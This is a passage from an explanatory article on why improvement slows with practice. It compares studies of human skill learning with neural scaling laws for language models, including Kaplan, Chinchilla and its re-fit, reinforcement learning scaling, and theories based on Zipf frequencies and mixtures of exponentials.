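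Ericsson objected that this analysis counted any structured activity meant to improve performance, not just deliberate practice. According to Ericsson (2020), *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, such activity includes attending lectures. Ericsson and Harwell removed the results that did not meet their criteria for practice and for measuring performance, and the share that practice explained rose to 29 percent. They then corrected for measurement error, because people misremember how much they practised and such errors weaken the measured correlation. This raised the share to 61 percent, so more than half of the final figure comes from the correction. According to Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick (2016), *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports*, the 2014 analysis had already allowed for a wide range of assumptions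 about measurement error, and practice still explained a comparatively small share.

The stricter definition creates a difficulty for Ericsson too. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* found no earlier study, including the 1993 one, that had counted only activities designed by a teacher. It also notes that at least one of the best violinists in the 1993 study must have practised less than some of the good ones. So the amount of practice matters a good deal in music and games, but talent, teaching and other differences between people may also matter.

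Both sides' percentages measure how much of the difference between people practice explains, not how much a person gains from it. If every violinist had practised for exactly 8,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though none of them could play without it. The low figure for professions therefore doesn't show that professionals can't improve. It fits Ericsson's view that simply doing a job, which Ericsson and Harwell call naive practice, brings little improvement after the early stages, but it also fits the possibility that performance in professions is hard to measure.

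Other evidence that long experience adds little has the same ambiguity. *Leveling Up Or Leveling Off?* reports that famous composers are more likely to have written their best piece in their 20s than in their 40s. This may be because composers stop learning or because something else changes with age.

Astral Codex Ten's *Skills Plateau Because Of Decay And Interference* suggests that forgetting could also hold people back. Suppose a doctor learns 100 facts a year and forgets 10 percent of what they know each year. Their knowledge will level off at 1,000 facts, however long they work. Learning 200 facts a year would double that level, so the limit depends partly on the rate of study.

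Sometimes people's results stop improving because their work gets harder. *The Learning Curve of Endoscopic Lumbar Interbody Fusion*, a review of a type of spinal surgery, notes that surgeons' results may even decline after they first level off, because the surgeons take on more difficult cases. Results that aren't adjusted for the difficulty of the cases would then hide real improvement.

### New methods in AI

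In AI, the closest equivalent to a change of strategy is a new architecture (the overall design of a network) or training method. Developers move along an existing scaling curve when they add data or compute, but a better method gives them a different curve. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, did this when it replaced older recurrent networks.

Because scaling exponents are small, a modest improvement in method can reduce loss as much as a large increase in compute. If reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.1, a method that lowers it by 10 percent at every scale has the same effect as about 2.9 times the compute. A better method may also look worse at first. If the old method's reducible loss is C^(−0.1), where C is the compute in some unit, and the new method's is 2 × C^(−0.15), the new method has the higher loss until C reaches 2^20, or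 about a million.

| Compute, C | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 million | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 billion | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The old method would need 31 times as much compute to match the new one at one billion units of compute. A laboratory that compared them only in small experiments would wrongly choose the old one, much as a player might give up a good strategy during the dip.

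The comparison is loose, though, because people keep most of their earlier skills when they change strategy. The Lego student still knew the order of the blocks, and Player 3534 could still fly. AI researchers usually replace one model with another trained from scratch, so mainly the data, the hardware and the researchers' knowledge carry over. Training methods that start from an existing model are closer to the human case.

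Another difference is that people often get worse while learning a new method, because they have to overcome an old habit. A new network has no such habit, and users can keep the old model until the new one is better. A graph of the best available model can therefore have plateaus and leaps but no dips, even if many experiments failed along the way. And while a player discovers a strategy by playing, a network does not redesign its own architecture during training, so people or AI systems have to do the research to change it.

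An asymptote estimated while a person or network uses one method may be only that method's limit. Clarke and Hunt recommend fitting an asymptote to repeated measurements of behaviour and interpret it as a performance limit. But in Donner and Hardy's data, later pieces of the players' learning curves tended to have higher asymptotes, so a limit estimated from a player's first hundred games could easily be too low. Estimates of a language model's irreducible loss can have the same problem. Part of that loss comes from the unpredictability of text, which no method can remove, but an estimate fitted to one architecture may also include errors that a better architecture would avoid.

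## What do neural scaling laws say?

In the example that ended the last section, the new method had a larger exponent than the old one, so its advantage grew with compute. Hestness and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared network designs in 2017. Two designs with very different internal connections, both trained to predict the next word of a text, had exponents within about 1 percent of each other. For networks that predict the next character, a different optimisation algorithm cut the error by about 5 percent but hardly changed how fast the error fell as the data grew.

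The exponent did depend on the task, and small differences in it make an enormous difference to the cost of improvement.

| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.0656 | 39,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Naming the object in a picture, one guess | 0.309 | 9 times |
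| Naming the object in a picture, five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times |

The last two rows are for the same networks scored under two different rules, so the exponent depends partly on how performance is measured, as it does for people.

A network with too few parameters soon stops improving as its training data grows. One speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million stopped after about 860 hours. Hestness and colleagues avoided this by matching each network's size to its data set, so their results don't separate the effect of more data from the effect of larger networks.

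### Size, data and compute

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how the loss of transformer language models depends on parameters, data and compute. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The loss followed a power law in each input as long as the other inputs weren't in short supply, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Making the network up to 40 times wider relative to its depth, with the same number of parameters, changed the loss by only a few percent.

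If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, ten times the compute reduces the loss by 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

These formulas have no asymptote. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss must eventually level off, but they saw no sign of this in their data. They also noticed that their laws would eventually conflict. Their compute law, which assumes that the amount of text grows slowly, at some point predicts a lower loss than their data law allows for that much text. The two laws meet at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, though they warned that the sizes could be off by a factor of ten either way. They suggested that 1.7 might be close to the irreducible loss.

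Training a model at that point would take about 9 × 10^23 operations, which in 2020 looked many orders of magnitude away. Within two years, DeepMind had used 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train its Gopher model.

By then, developers had also followed the advice in the 2020 results. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers built larger and larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

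### Chinchilla and the loss formula

That advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

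Much of the disagreement came from the size of the optimisation steps. Developers usually shrink the steps during training because large steps keep the loss high. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so their figures for short training came from partway through longer runs, before the steps had shrunk. This made short training look worse than it was, so small budgets seemed to need more text than they did, and the need for text seemed to grow more slowly with budget than it does. Many of the 2020 models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

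Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal model of the text would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

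The first published coefficients were also wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best balance of model size and training data in three ways. Two implied about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used for Chinchilla, but the third, a fitted formula, implied about 70. To find out why, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published graph by reading each dot's position and colour, and fitted the formula again.

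| Coefficient | Hoffmann and colleagues | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

With the new coefficients, the formula also gives about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the error arose because the program searching for the best coefficients had stopped too early. It stopped early because they had averaged the errors of the fit over the data points instead of adding them up. This also explains why they had reported an impossibly precise result, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would have required about 600,000 training runs. Some coefficients are uncertain even in the re-fit, where the standard error of B is more than half of B.

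The re-fitted formula shows why Chinchilla beat Gopher. The third row of the next table describes a hypothetical model with the same size and amount of training text as Meta's later LLaMA-3 8B, but trained with the text and methods of 2022.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
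| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| As LLaMA-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.02 |

All three models take between 5 and 7 × 10^23 operations to train. Gopher has the smallest size term, but it was trained on so little text that its data term is large. The small model has a small data term but a large size term. Developers build such models anyway, because a model with a ninth of Chinchilla's parameters costs far less to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts LLaMA-3 8B at 1,875 tokens per parameter and stresses that a ratio of 20 is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget.

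### The exponent for compute

The formula contains parameters and tokens but not compute. To get a law for compute, suppose that a developer has C operations to spend and divides them in the best way. Training takes about 6ND operations, so D = C/(6N), and the reducible loss is

A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N makes the first term smaller and the second larger, since a larger model leaves less compute for text. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, and there

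α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The best model therefore keeps the two terms in a fixed ratio. Substituting C/(6N) for D and solving for N shows that the best N is proportional to C^(β/(α + β)). The size term, A/N^α, is then proportional to C^(−αβ/(α + β)). The data term stays in proportion to it, so the whole reducible loss falls at the same rate. The exponent for compute is

αβ/(α + β)

The exponent for compute is 0.155 with Hoffmann's coefficients and 0.178 with the re-fitted ones. It is about half of α or β because extra compute has to cover increases in both parameters and text. With a hundred times the compute, a model can have roughly ten times the parameters and train on ten times the text.

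If reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.15, ten times the compute reduces it by about 30 percent, because 10^(−0.15) is about 0.71. Halving it takes about 100 times as much compute, whereas halving the total loss with Kaplan's exponent took a million times as much.

Most of the gap between 100 and a million arises because the first figure is for halving the reducible loss and the second is for halving the total loss. The steepness of the total loss on log-log axes is the exponent for the reducible loss multiplied by the reducible share of the total. With the re-fitted exponent, the steepness matches Kaplan's figure of 0.05 when 28 percent of the total loss is reducible. For Chinchilla the reducible share is 8 percent and the steepness only 0.014, so ten times the compute would lower the total loss by about 3 percent. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the reducible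 loss by about a third, but the percentage drop in total loss keeps getting smaller as the reducible share shrinks.

### How much loss is left?

The reducible loss can't be measured directly because it depends on an estimate of E, the irreducible loss. Suppose a developer multiplies compute by ten and the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.94. The table shows how this result looks under four assumptions about E.

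| Assumed irreducible loss | Share of the reducible loss removed | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | Total loss after another million times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | About 10^23 times | 1.62 |
| 1.7 | 20% | 1,300 times | 1.76 |
| 1.8 | 30% | 88 times | 1.82 |
| 1.9 | 60% | 6 times | 1.90 |

The higher the assumed asymptote, the faster the model seems to be learning what remains, and the less it has left to learn. The same row can therefore be used to argue that scaling works well, by citing the 60 percent, or that it is nearly finished, by citing the 1.90. The asymptotes of the two curves fitted for the person who practised key presses differed in the same way.

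For language models, the estimates of E are close together, but so little reducible loss is left that small differences matter. Chinchilla's estimated reducible loss is 0.23 with the original coefficients and 0.16 with the re-fit. The re-fit's standard error for E is 0.03, about a fifth of the lower estimate.

Kaplan and colleagues gave a good reason to care about the reducible part of the loss. If a string of random tokens were added to every text, no model could predict them, so the average loss would rise by a constant. Every later improvement would then be a smaller percentage of the total, even though the models had learned just as much. They thought that even a small decrease in the reducible part might bring a large gain in what a model can do. How far task scores can be predicted from loss is a separate question.

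The form of the equation is also unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann's exponents with an idea from Kaplan's equation, in which the effects of size and data interact instead of adding up. In one large collection of training runs, its typical error for models larger than those in the fit was about a third of that of Hoffmann's formula. But for the most distant predictions, it was hardly better (2.32 against 2.46) when both formulas were fitted to the full range of data. D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2026), in *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves*, also note cases where the exponent changes from one range to another, which a single power law would miss.

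### Reinforcement learning

Once a language model has learned to predict text (pre-training), developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. It can't go above 1, so its curve has to level off.

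Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time measuring where. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. They described the pass rate, R, with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

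R₀ is the starting pass rate, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s is the steepness. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of their largest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

For the best recipe, s was about 2. A model on such a curve has made 20 percent of its total gain at half of C_mid, 80 percent at twice C_mid and 99 percent at ten times C_mid. Well past C_mid, each doubling of compute cuts the remaining gap to about a quarter of its size. The gap then follows a power law with an exponent of 2, far steeper than anything in pre-training, so the ceiling is what limits the model.

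Each ceiling was specific to one model and one method, whereas the exponents in Hestness's experiments did not depend on the method. Doing one calculation at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of the same recipe differed by only about 0.02. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

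Each of these curves follows a single model through repeated passes over the same problems, so they resemble human practice curves more than the pre-training laws do.

According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), performance usually levels off so late that most training runs stop before it does, and several teams in 2026 used a simpler formula in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. This formula and the one with a ceiling both fitted the data almost perfectly. Their predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. A developer who has data only from the middle of the curve can't tell from the fit how high performance will go.

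In October 2025 Toby Ord estimated much lower returns to reinforcement learning compute. Using charts that OpenAI had published for its early reasoning models o1 and o3, he estimated that raising a score from 20 to 80 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, took about 10,000 times as much of this compute. On an S-curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, this corresponds to a steepness of about 0.3. With a steepness of 2, the same rise would take only 4 times as much compute.

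The two figures measure different things. Khatri and colleagues followed one model towards its own ceiling, while Ord's figure spans two generations of models and counts progress towards a perfect score. Ord's evidence is also thin, since it comes mainly from one company's charts and one kind of test. But if his estimate is even roughly right, reinforcement learning improved models with little extra compute only while it was a small share of the total. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75 percent as much compute as pre-training. Multiplying that by ten would raise total training compute by about a third. A second tenfold increase would more than triple the new total, and a third would raise it eightfold again.

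### Computation at run time

Developers can also have a finished model write out more reasoning before it answers. Ord found that about 100 times as much computation at run time typically raised a score from 20 to 80 percent. That is 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase, compared with 15 for reinforcement learning. The two effects are hard to separate because reinforcement learning also teaches a model to use a long chain of reasoning well.

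A model given more thinking time can score higher without learning anything, much as a student might when given three hours for an exam instead of one. A graph of scores against thinking time looks like a learning curve, but the gain disappears if the developer cuts the thinking time again. The developer also pays for thinking time with every question, but for training only once.

### Two meanings of "diminishing returns"

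In November 2026, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published the report that its expert panel produces every five years. One of the panel's main conclusions is that scaling drove the chief advances of the past five years but is now running into shortages of data and compute, so progress is coming to depend more on reasoning and run-time computation (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The panel also expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more in the next phase (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*).

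The loss formula shows what a shortage of data would do. Suppose Chinchilla's developers had only 1.4 trillion tokens and put all further compute into a larger model. With the re-fitted coefficients, the first tenfold increase in compute would remove 29 percent of the remaining reducible loss, the second 18 percent and the third 10 percent. If the training data could grow along with the model, each tenfold increase would remove 34 percent. With the data fixed, the data term would stay at 0.075 however large the model became, so the loss would level off at a new, higher asymptote.

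Text written by other models could in principle make up for the shortage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that such synthetic data still isn't replacing real data in pre-training, though improving data quality and post-training shows promise. Higher-quality text could also ease the shortage, because models trained on it need fewer tokens per parameter, according to an earlier finding that Besiroglu and colleagues mention.

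A shortage of money or chips, by contrast, does not change the curve. Developers who used to increase compute tenfold but can now only double it get a smaller improvement, which is still what the scaling law predicts for a doubling.

People often call this pattern "diminishing returns". Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that power laws mean diminishing returns with increasing scale, and the years of rapid progress that followed took place under those laws. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a short note on the writer Gwern's website, argues that the phrase should instead mean results worse than the known power laws predict. By that standard, if the law predicts that ten times the compute will cut a model's reducible loss by a third, a cut of a third does not count as diminishing returns, but a cut of only a sixth does.

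The stricter meaning is more useful to a forecaster, because only a shortfall of that kind gives new information about the curve. Even then, the cause may be a mistake that developers can fix. When Hestness and colleagues' language models began to do worse than the power law predicted on larger data sets, the researchers tried larger steps and larger batches of examples, which usually closed much of the gap.

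The AI100 panel's conclusion is mostly about whether developers can keep supplying the inputs, so the scaling laws could still hold even if the panel is right. The panel didn't predict a general slowdown. It called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expected the next five to be just as surprising if that pace continues. Outsiders can seldom check whether a new model follows the scaling curve, since they would need its size, training data and loss, and Stanford HAI reports that the leading laboratories no longer disclose even the number of parameters.

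## Do the two kinds of curve have a common cause?

Psychologists and machine learning researchers have separately tried to explain why improvement slows down, and several of their explanations use the same mathematics. Novikov argues that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on the environment, meaning how often the learner meets each kind of situation, and only secondarily on the learner. If so, a person drilling one task and a language model trained on internet text could learn in much the same way and still produce different curves, an exponential for the person and a power law for the model.

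### Rare situations

Suppose that a learner meets one situation at a time, masters each one the first time it comes up, and never forgets. Let p_k be the probability that the next situation is number k. The probability that number k has not come up in D examples is (1 − p_k)^D. Multiplying this by p_k and adding over all situations gives the probability that the next situation will be new to the learner:

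x(D) = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^D

This is the learner's expected error. With K equally common situations, every p_k is 1/K, and the sum is (1 − 1/K)^D, or about e^(−D/K). The curve is exponential because every unseen situation is equally likely to come up next, so each example reduces the expected error by the same fraction.

Situations are seldom equally common. In a typical English text, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, and the third about a third as often. Linguists call this pattern Zipf's law. More generally, suppose that the frequency of the k-th most common situation is proportional to k^(−(1+β)), where β is above zero. After D examples, the learner has probably met every situation whose frequency is above about 1/D. These are the situations up to some rank n, and n grows in proportion to D^(1/(1+β)). The error that remains is the combined frequency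 of everything rarer, which is proportional to n^(−β). Substituting for n shows that the error is proportional to

D^(−β/(1+β))

This is a power law, with an exponent of 1/2 if β is 1. The next table gives the same learner's error in three environments.

| Examples, D | 1,000 equally common situations | Zipf frequencies, β = 1 | Zipf frequencies, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 6.9% | 74% |
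| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 0.69% | 48% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 0.069% | 32% |

The two Zipf environments are heavy-tailed, which means a few situations are common but the many rare ones together still matter. The learner deals with the common ones early and then waits longer and longer for the rest.

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) derived the same sum for a program that memorises labelled examples and fails on anything it has not seen. Hutter wanted to explain why the error of neural networks falls so slowly as their training data grow. Standard theory for models of fixed size gives exponents of 1/2 or 1, but the exponents measured in experiments on large networks are smaller. If the frequencies of the examples follow Zipf's law, the memorising program's error can fall with any exponent between 0 and 1.

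Hutter calls the program "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, and its results depend on some convenient assumptions. For example, the error falls exponentially only if the labels are perfectly reliable. If some labels are wrong, the program has to see an item several times to learn its usual label, and the squared error falls in proportion to 1/D even when there are few items and all are equally common.

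Ordinary words are also a problem for the formula, because their β is close to zero, which makes it predict almost no improvement. Hutter tried the program on the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the different words appear only once. The error followed a power law fairly well at first but later fell faster as the program ran out of new words, because this kind of power law holds only while the supply of rare items lasts.

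### The quantization model and its tests

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply the argument to skills. They suppose that a language model learns indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with those that are useful most often. A quantum might be a fact or the ability to continue a sequence of numbers. If the frequency with which quanta are useful follows Zipf's law, a network that has learned the first n of them has a reducible loss proportional to n^(−β).

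The number n depends on the network's size and the amount of training data. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's size, and the exponent for parameters is β. If every quantum needs the same number of examples, n grows as D^(1/(1+β)), and the exponent for data is β/(1+β), as in Hutter's theory. The loss should therefore fall more slowly with data than with parameters.

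The scaling laws of the last section mostly don't fit this prediction. Kaplan's parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a data exponent of 0.071, but the measured one was 0.095. Hoffmann's original coefficients come closer, since 0.339 implies 0.253 and the published figure was 0.285. The re-fitted coefficients are further off, since 0.348 implies 0.258 and the re-fit gives 0.366. Michaud and colleagues, who wrote before the re-fit, compared exponents from many studies and found them too messy to decide the matter. They also mention a likely weakness in their assumptions, which is that larger networks learn more from each example as well as having more room.

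They first tested the model on an artificial task where they knew what the quanta were. The network received 100 binary digits and a label naming one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to say whether the number of ones among three particular digits was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed Zipf's law with β at 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, earlier for common subtasks than for rare ones. The average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, as a power law.

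The theory predicted the exponents less accurately. It predicted that loss would fall in proportion to the number of training steps raised to the power −0.29, but the measured exponent was about −0.45. The network learned the rare subtasks sooner than their frequencies implied. So the frequencies alone did not determine how fast the curve fell, even in an environment built to suit the theory.

The theory fits real language models even less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as it should if each of those tokens depended on a single quantum. For most tokens, it fell at several sizes. The theory can explain this if those tokens depend on many quanta, but a smooth process without quanta would look the same.

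Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would push its parameters in similar directions during training. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing number sequences. Group size fell as rank to the power −1.24, while the models' scaling law implied −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and consider the two figures compatible. But β is the exponent's size minus 1, so an uncertainty of 0.2 allows any β from 0.04 to 0.44, and the upper end would mean a scaling law about five times as steep as the real one. On the artificial task, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave −1.1.

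Board games allow a better test, because the experimenter can change how often positions come up. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained networks to play four games with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. The frequencies of positions followed Zipf's law, and roughly followed it even when the moves were random. This happens because every game passes through the same few early positions and then branches out.

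In Connect Four, the common positions are the hardest to evaluate, because many games can follow from them. The networks still evaluated them best, which suggests that frequency mattered more than difficulty. Error rose gradually as positions became rarer, without the sharp boundary between learned and unlearned that the quantization model assumes.

Neumann and Gros then varied how randomly the trained networks chose their moves, which changed how often different positions appeared in the test games. The exponent relating playing strength to network size changed with these frequencies, even in a range where the quality of the moves stayed the same. This is good evidence that the environment affects the curve, but not for the formula, because the relation between the two exponents was curved and the quantization model predicts a straight line. The formula also doesn't apply to the positions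 seen in training, because their Zipf exponents were about 0.8 to 1.0, which makes β zero or negative.

### Mixtures of fast and slow learning

The sum for rare situations is a mixture of exponentials. Each situation contributes a term close to p_k × e^(−p_k D), so its learning rate equals its frequency, p_k. The averages of fast and slow learners that misled psychologists about human practice are mixtures too.

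For one common distribution of rates, the average is exactly a power law. Suppose that a learner with rate λ has an error of e^(−λt) after t trials, and that the rates in a group follow a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−λ/b). Here α sets the shape of the distribution and b its scale. The area under this curve is proportional to b^α. To average the errors, multiply the density by e^(−λt). The result has the same form, with b replaced by b/(1 + bt), so its area is proportional to (b/(1 + bt))^α. Dividing by the original area gives the average error:

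(1 + bt)^(−α)

If α is 0.5 and b is 1, the average falls to half its starting value after 3 trials, a quarter after 15 and an eighth after 63, even though every member of the group follows an exponential curve. Novikov cites evidence that learning rates follow a gamma distribution, both in large samples of people learning cognitive skills and in factory assembly times.

The late part of such a curve depends on the slowest learners. If everyone's rate is at least m, the average gains a factor of e^(−mt) and becomes e^(−mt) × (1 + bt)^(−α). This is nearly the APEX function that Heathcote and colleagues fitted to practice data, which behaves like a power law at first and an exponential later. The power law continues indefinitely only if some members of the group hardly learn at all.

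Something similar happens inside a single neural network. Close to a minimum, its loss is roughly a bowl with steep sides in some directions and shallow ones in others. The error in each direction shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the steepness. With a step size of 0.1, the error halves in about 3 steps in a direction of steepness 1, and in about 350 steps in a direction of steepness 0.01. The total error is a mixture of these exponentials. If the initial error follows a gamma distribution over steepness, the total follows the same formula as for the group of people.

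A psychologist can recover the exponentials by fitting each person separately, but the steep and shallow directions all belong to one network, which itself improves according to a power law. The bowl is also only an approximation. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) object in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* that theories of this type replace deep networks with simpler methods that are too weak to explain what modern language and vision models can do.

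### Chunks, hierarchies and dimensions

The chunking theory of human practice, as Rosenbloom and Newell set it out in 1982, rests on three assumptions:

- People perform a task in terms of chunks, and dealing with one chunk takes less time than dealing with its parts.
- People learn chunks at a constant average rate from the patterns they meet.
- The larger a pattern is, the less often it comes up again.

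In Seibel's experiment with ten lights, a particular setting of one light comes up on about half the trials, a particular setting of five lights on about one in 32, and a particular setting of all ten on one in 1,023. A beginner quickly learns small chunks and uses them constantly. The larger chunks learned later save more time when they apply but apply much less often, so practice brings less and less improvement even though the person keeps learning chunks at the same rate.

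Rosenbloom and Newell wrote a program that did the task this way, but it ran so slowly that they completed only nine trials, with five lights. For the long simulation, they used a simpler program that kept track of the chunks and estimated the time. Each trial took 13 cycles plus 31 for every pattern used, so a trial took 168 cycles with five patterns and 44 with one. Over 72,633 trials, the times lay close to a straight line on log-log axes.

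The simulation shows that chunking can produce a power law, but Rosenbloom and Newell had to slow the program's learning to get one. If it had learned a chunk at every opportunity, it would have mastered the task within about four passes through the 1,023 patterns, so they gave it a 1 in 100 chance of learning a chunk each time. The straight line must eventually end, because no trial can take less than 44 cycles.

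A similar explanation for machine learning is based on the way small units of text combine into larger ones. Cagnetta and colleagues generated artificial data from a grammar in which each symbol expands into a group of lower-level symbols, over several levels. In one task, a model had to name the top symbol given only the bottom level. When all the rules of the grammar were equally common, the error stayed high for a long time and then fell, following an S-shaped curve. When the rules at one level followed Zipf's law, the error eventually fell as a power law with the exponent β/(1+β), as in Hutter's theory.

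The other task was to predict the last token of a sequence, which is closer to what language models do. Here the error followed a power law even when all the rules were equally common, and Zipf frequencies changed the details of the curve but not its exponent. The exponent came from the grammar's hierarchy. A network first learns how the last token depends on its immediate neighbours. With more data, it can detect the fainter influence of larger and more distant groups of tokens. In this theory too, networks learn large patterns late, but because their effects are harder to detect rather than because they are rare. If real text resembles the grammar, the frequencies of rare items do not set a language model's exponent.

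A third type of explanation uses the data's number of dimensions, roughly the number of independent ways examples can vary. In Hutter's illustration, a model approximates a function by dividing the space of inputs into a grid of cells. Halving the width of the cells halves the error, but it takes 4 times as many cells in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. If each cell needs a parameter, the error is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −1/d, where d is the number of dimensions.

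Real networks do better than a grid, and their exponent depends on the dimension of the data as the network represents them, which is much lower than the number of raw inputs. Novikov gives about 4/d as a typical result for the exponent, where d is that dimension. Kaplan's exponent for parameters, 0.076, would then correspond to about 53 dimensions. This account has no obvious counterpart in studies of practice, because a person repeating a fixed task doesn't have to fill in the gaps between examples.

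### Racing memories

In 1988 the psychologist Gordon Logan proposed instance theory, in which a person stores a separate memory each time they deal with an item. When the item returns, the person starts retrieving all these memories while also working through the slower method they used at first, and they use whichever answer comes first. The more memories they have, the sooner that answer is likely to come. The theory doesn't depend on rare situations or large patterns.

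Suppose each memory takes a random time between 0 and 1,000 milliseconds to retrieve, with all times equally likely. The fastest of n memories then takes 1,000/(n + 1) milliseconds on average, which is 500 with one memory, 100 with nine and 10 with 99. This average falls at close to a power law with an exponent of 1, and other distributions of retrieval times give other exponents.

The theory also predicts that the spread of a person's times shrinks in step with their average, which is roughly what Evans and colleagues found. But it predicts a power law when one person answers the same question repeatedly, and Heathcote and colleagues found in their survey that exponentials fit better even in that case.

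Like Logan's learner, Hutter's program stores every example. But it gains nothing from seeing an item again, while Logan's learner gets faster every time.

Models that try a problem many times are a closer counterpart to the race. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, an exponential in k. Neumann and Gros describe a 2025 proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues that the average of this chance over many problems becomes a power law when p varies widely and is tiny for some of them. The mathematics is the same as for rare situations, with hard problems in their place.

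### Environment or learner?

Novikov's thesis would explain why individual people in laboratories mostly follow exponentials while language models follow power laws. A typical experiment repeats a small set of items about equally often, whereas a language model's training text contains a few very common patterns and a huge number of rare ones. In the experiments on board games and artificial data, changing only the frequencies often changed the curve, which supports the thesis.

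Seibel's experiment fits less well. If each of the 1,023 patterns were a situation that had to be mastered once, the error would have been almost zero after 10,000 trials, yet the person was still improving after 50,000. Novikov could reply that the situations are the smaller patterns inside the display, which do differ in frequency. This is plausible, and it is also the third assumption of the chunking theory. But if defenders of the theory can choose what counts as a situation after seeing the curve, they can explain almost any result.

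The slow starts in human practice are a more serious difficulty. In a mixture of exponentials, the relative learning rate can only fall or stay level, because the fast components finish first. But it rises in the delayed exponential, which usually fitted best in the analysis by Evans and colleagues. No set of frequencies can produce this rise if a learner masters each situation the first time it occurs. The learner must either need several encounters to master a situation or get better at learning along the way.

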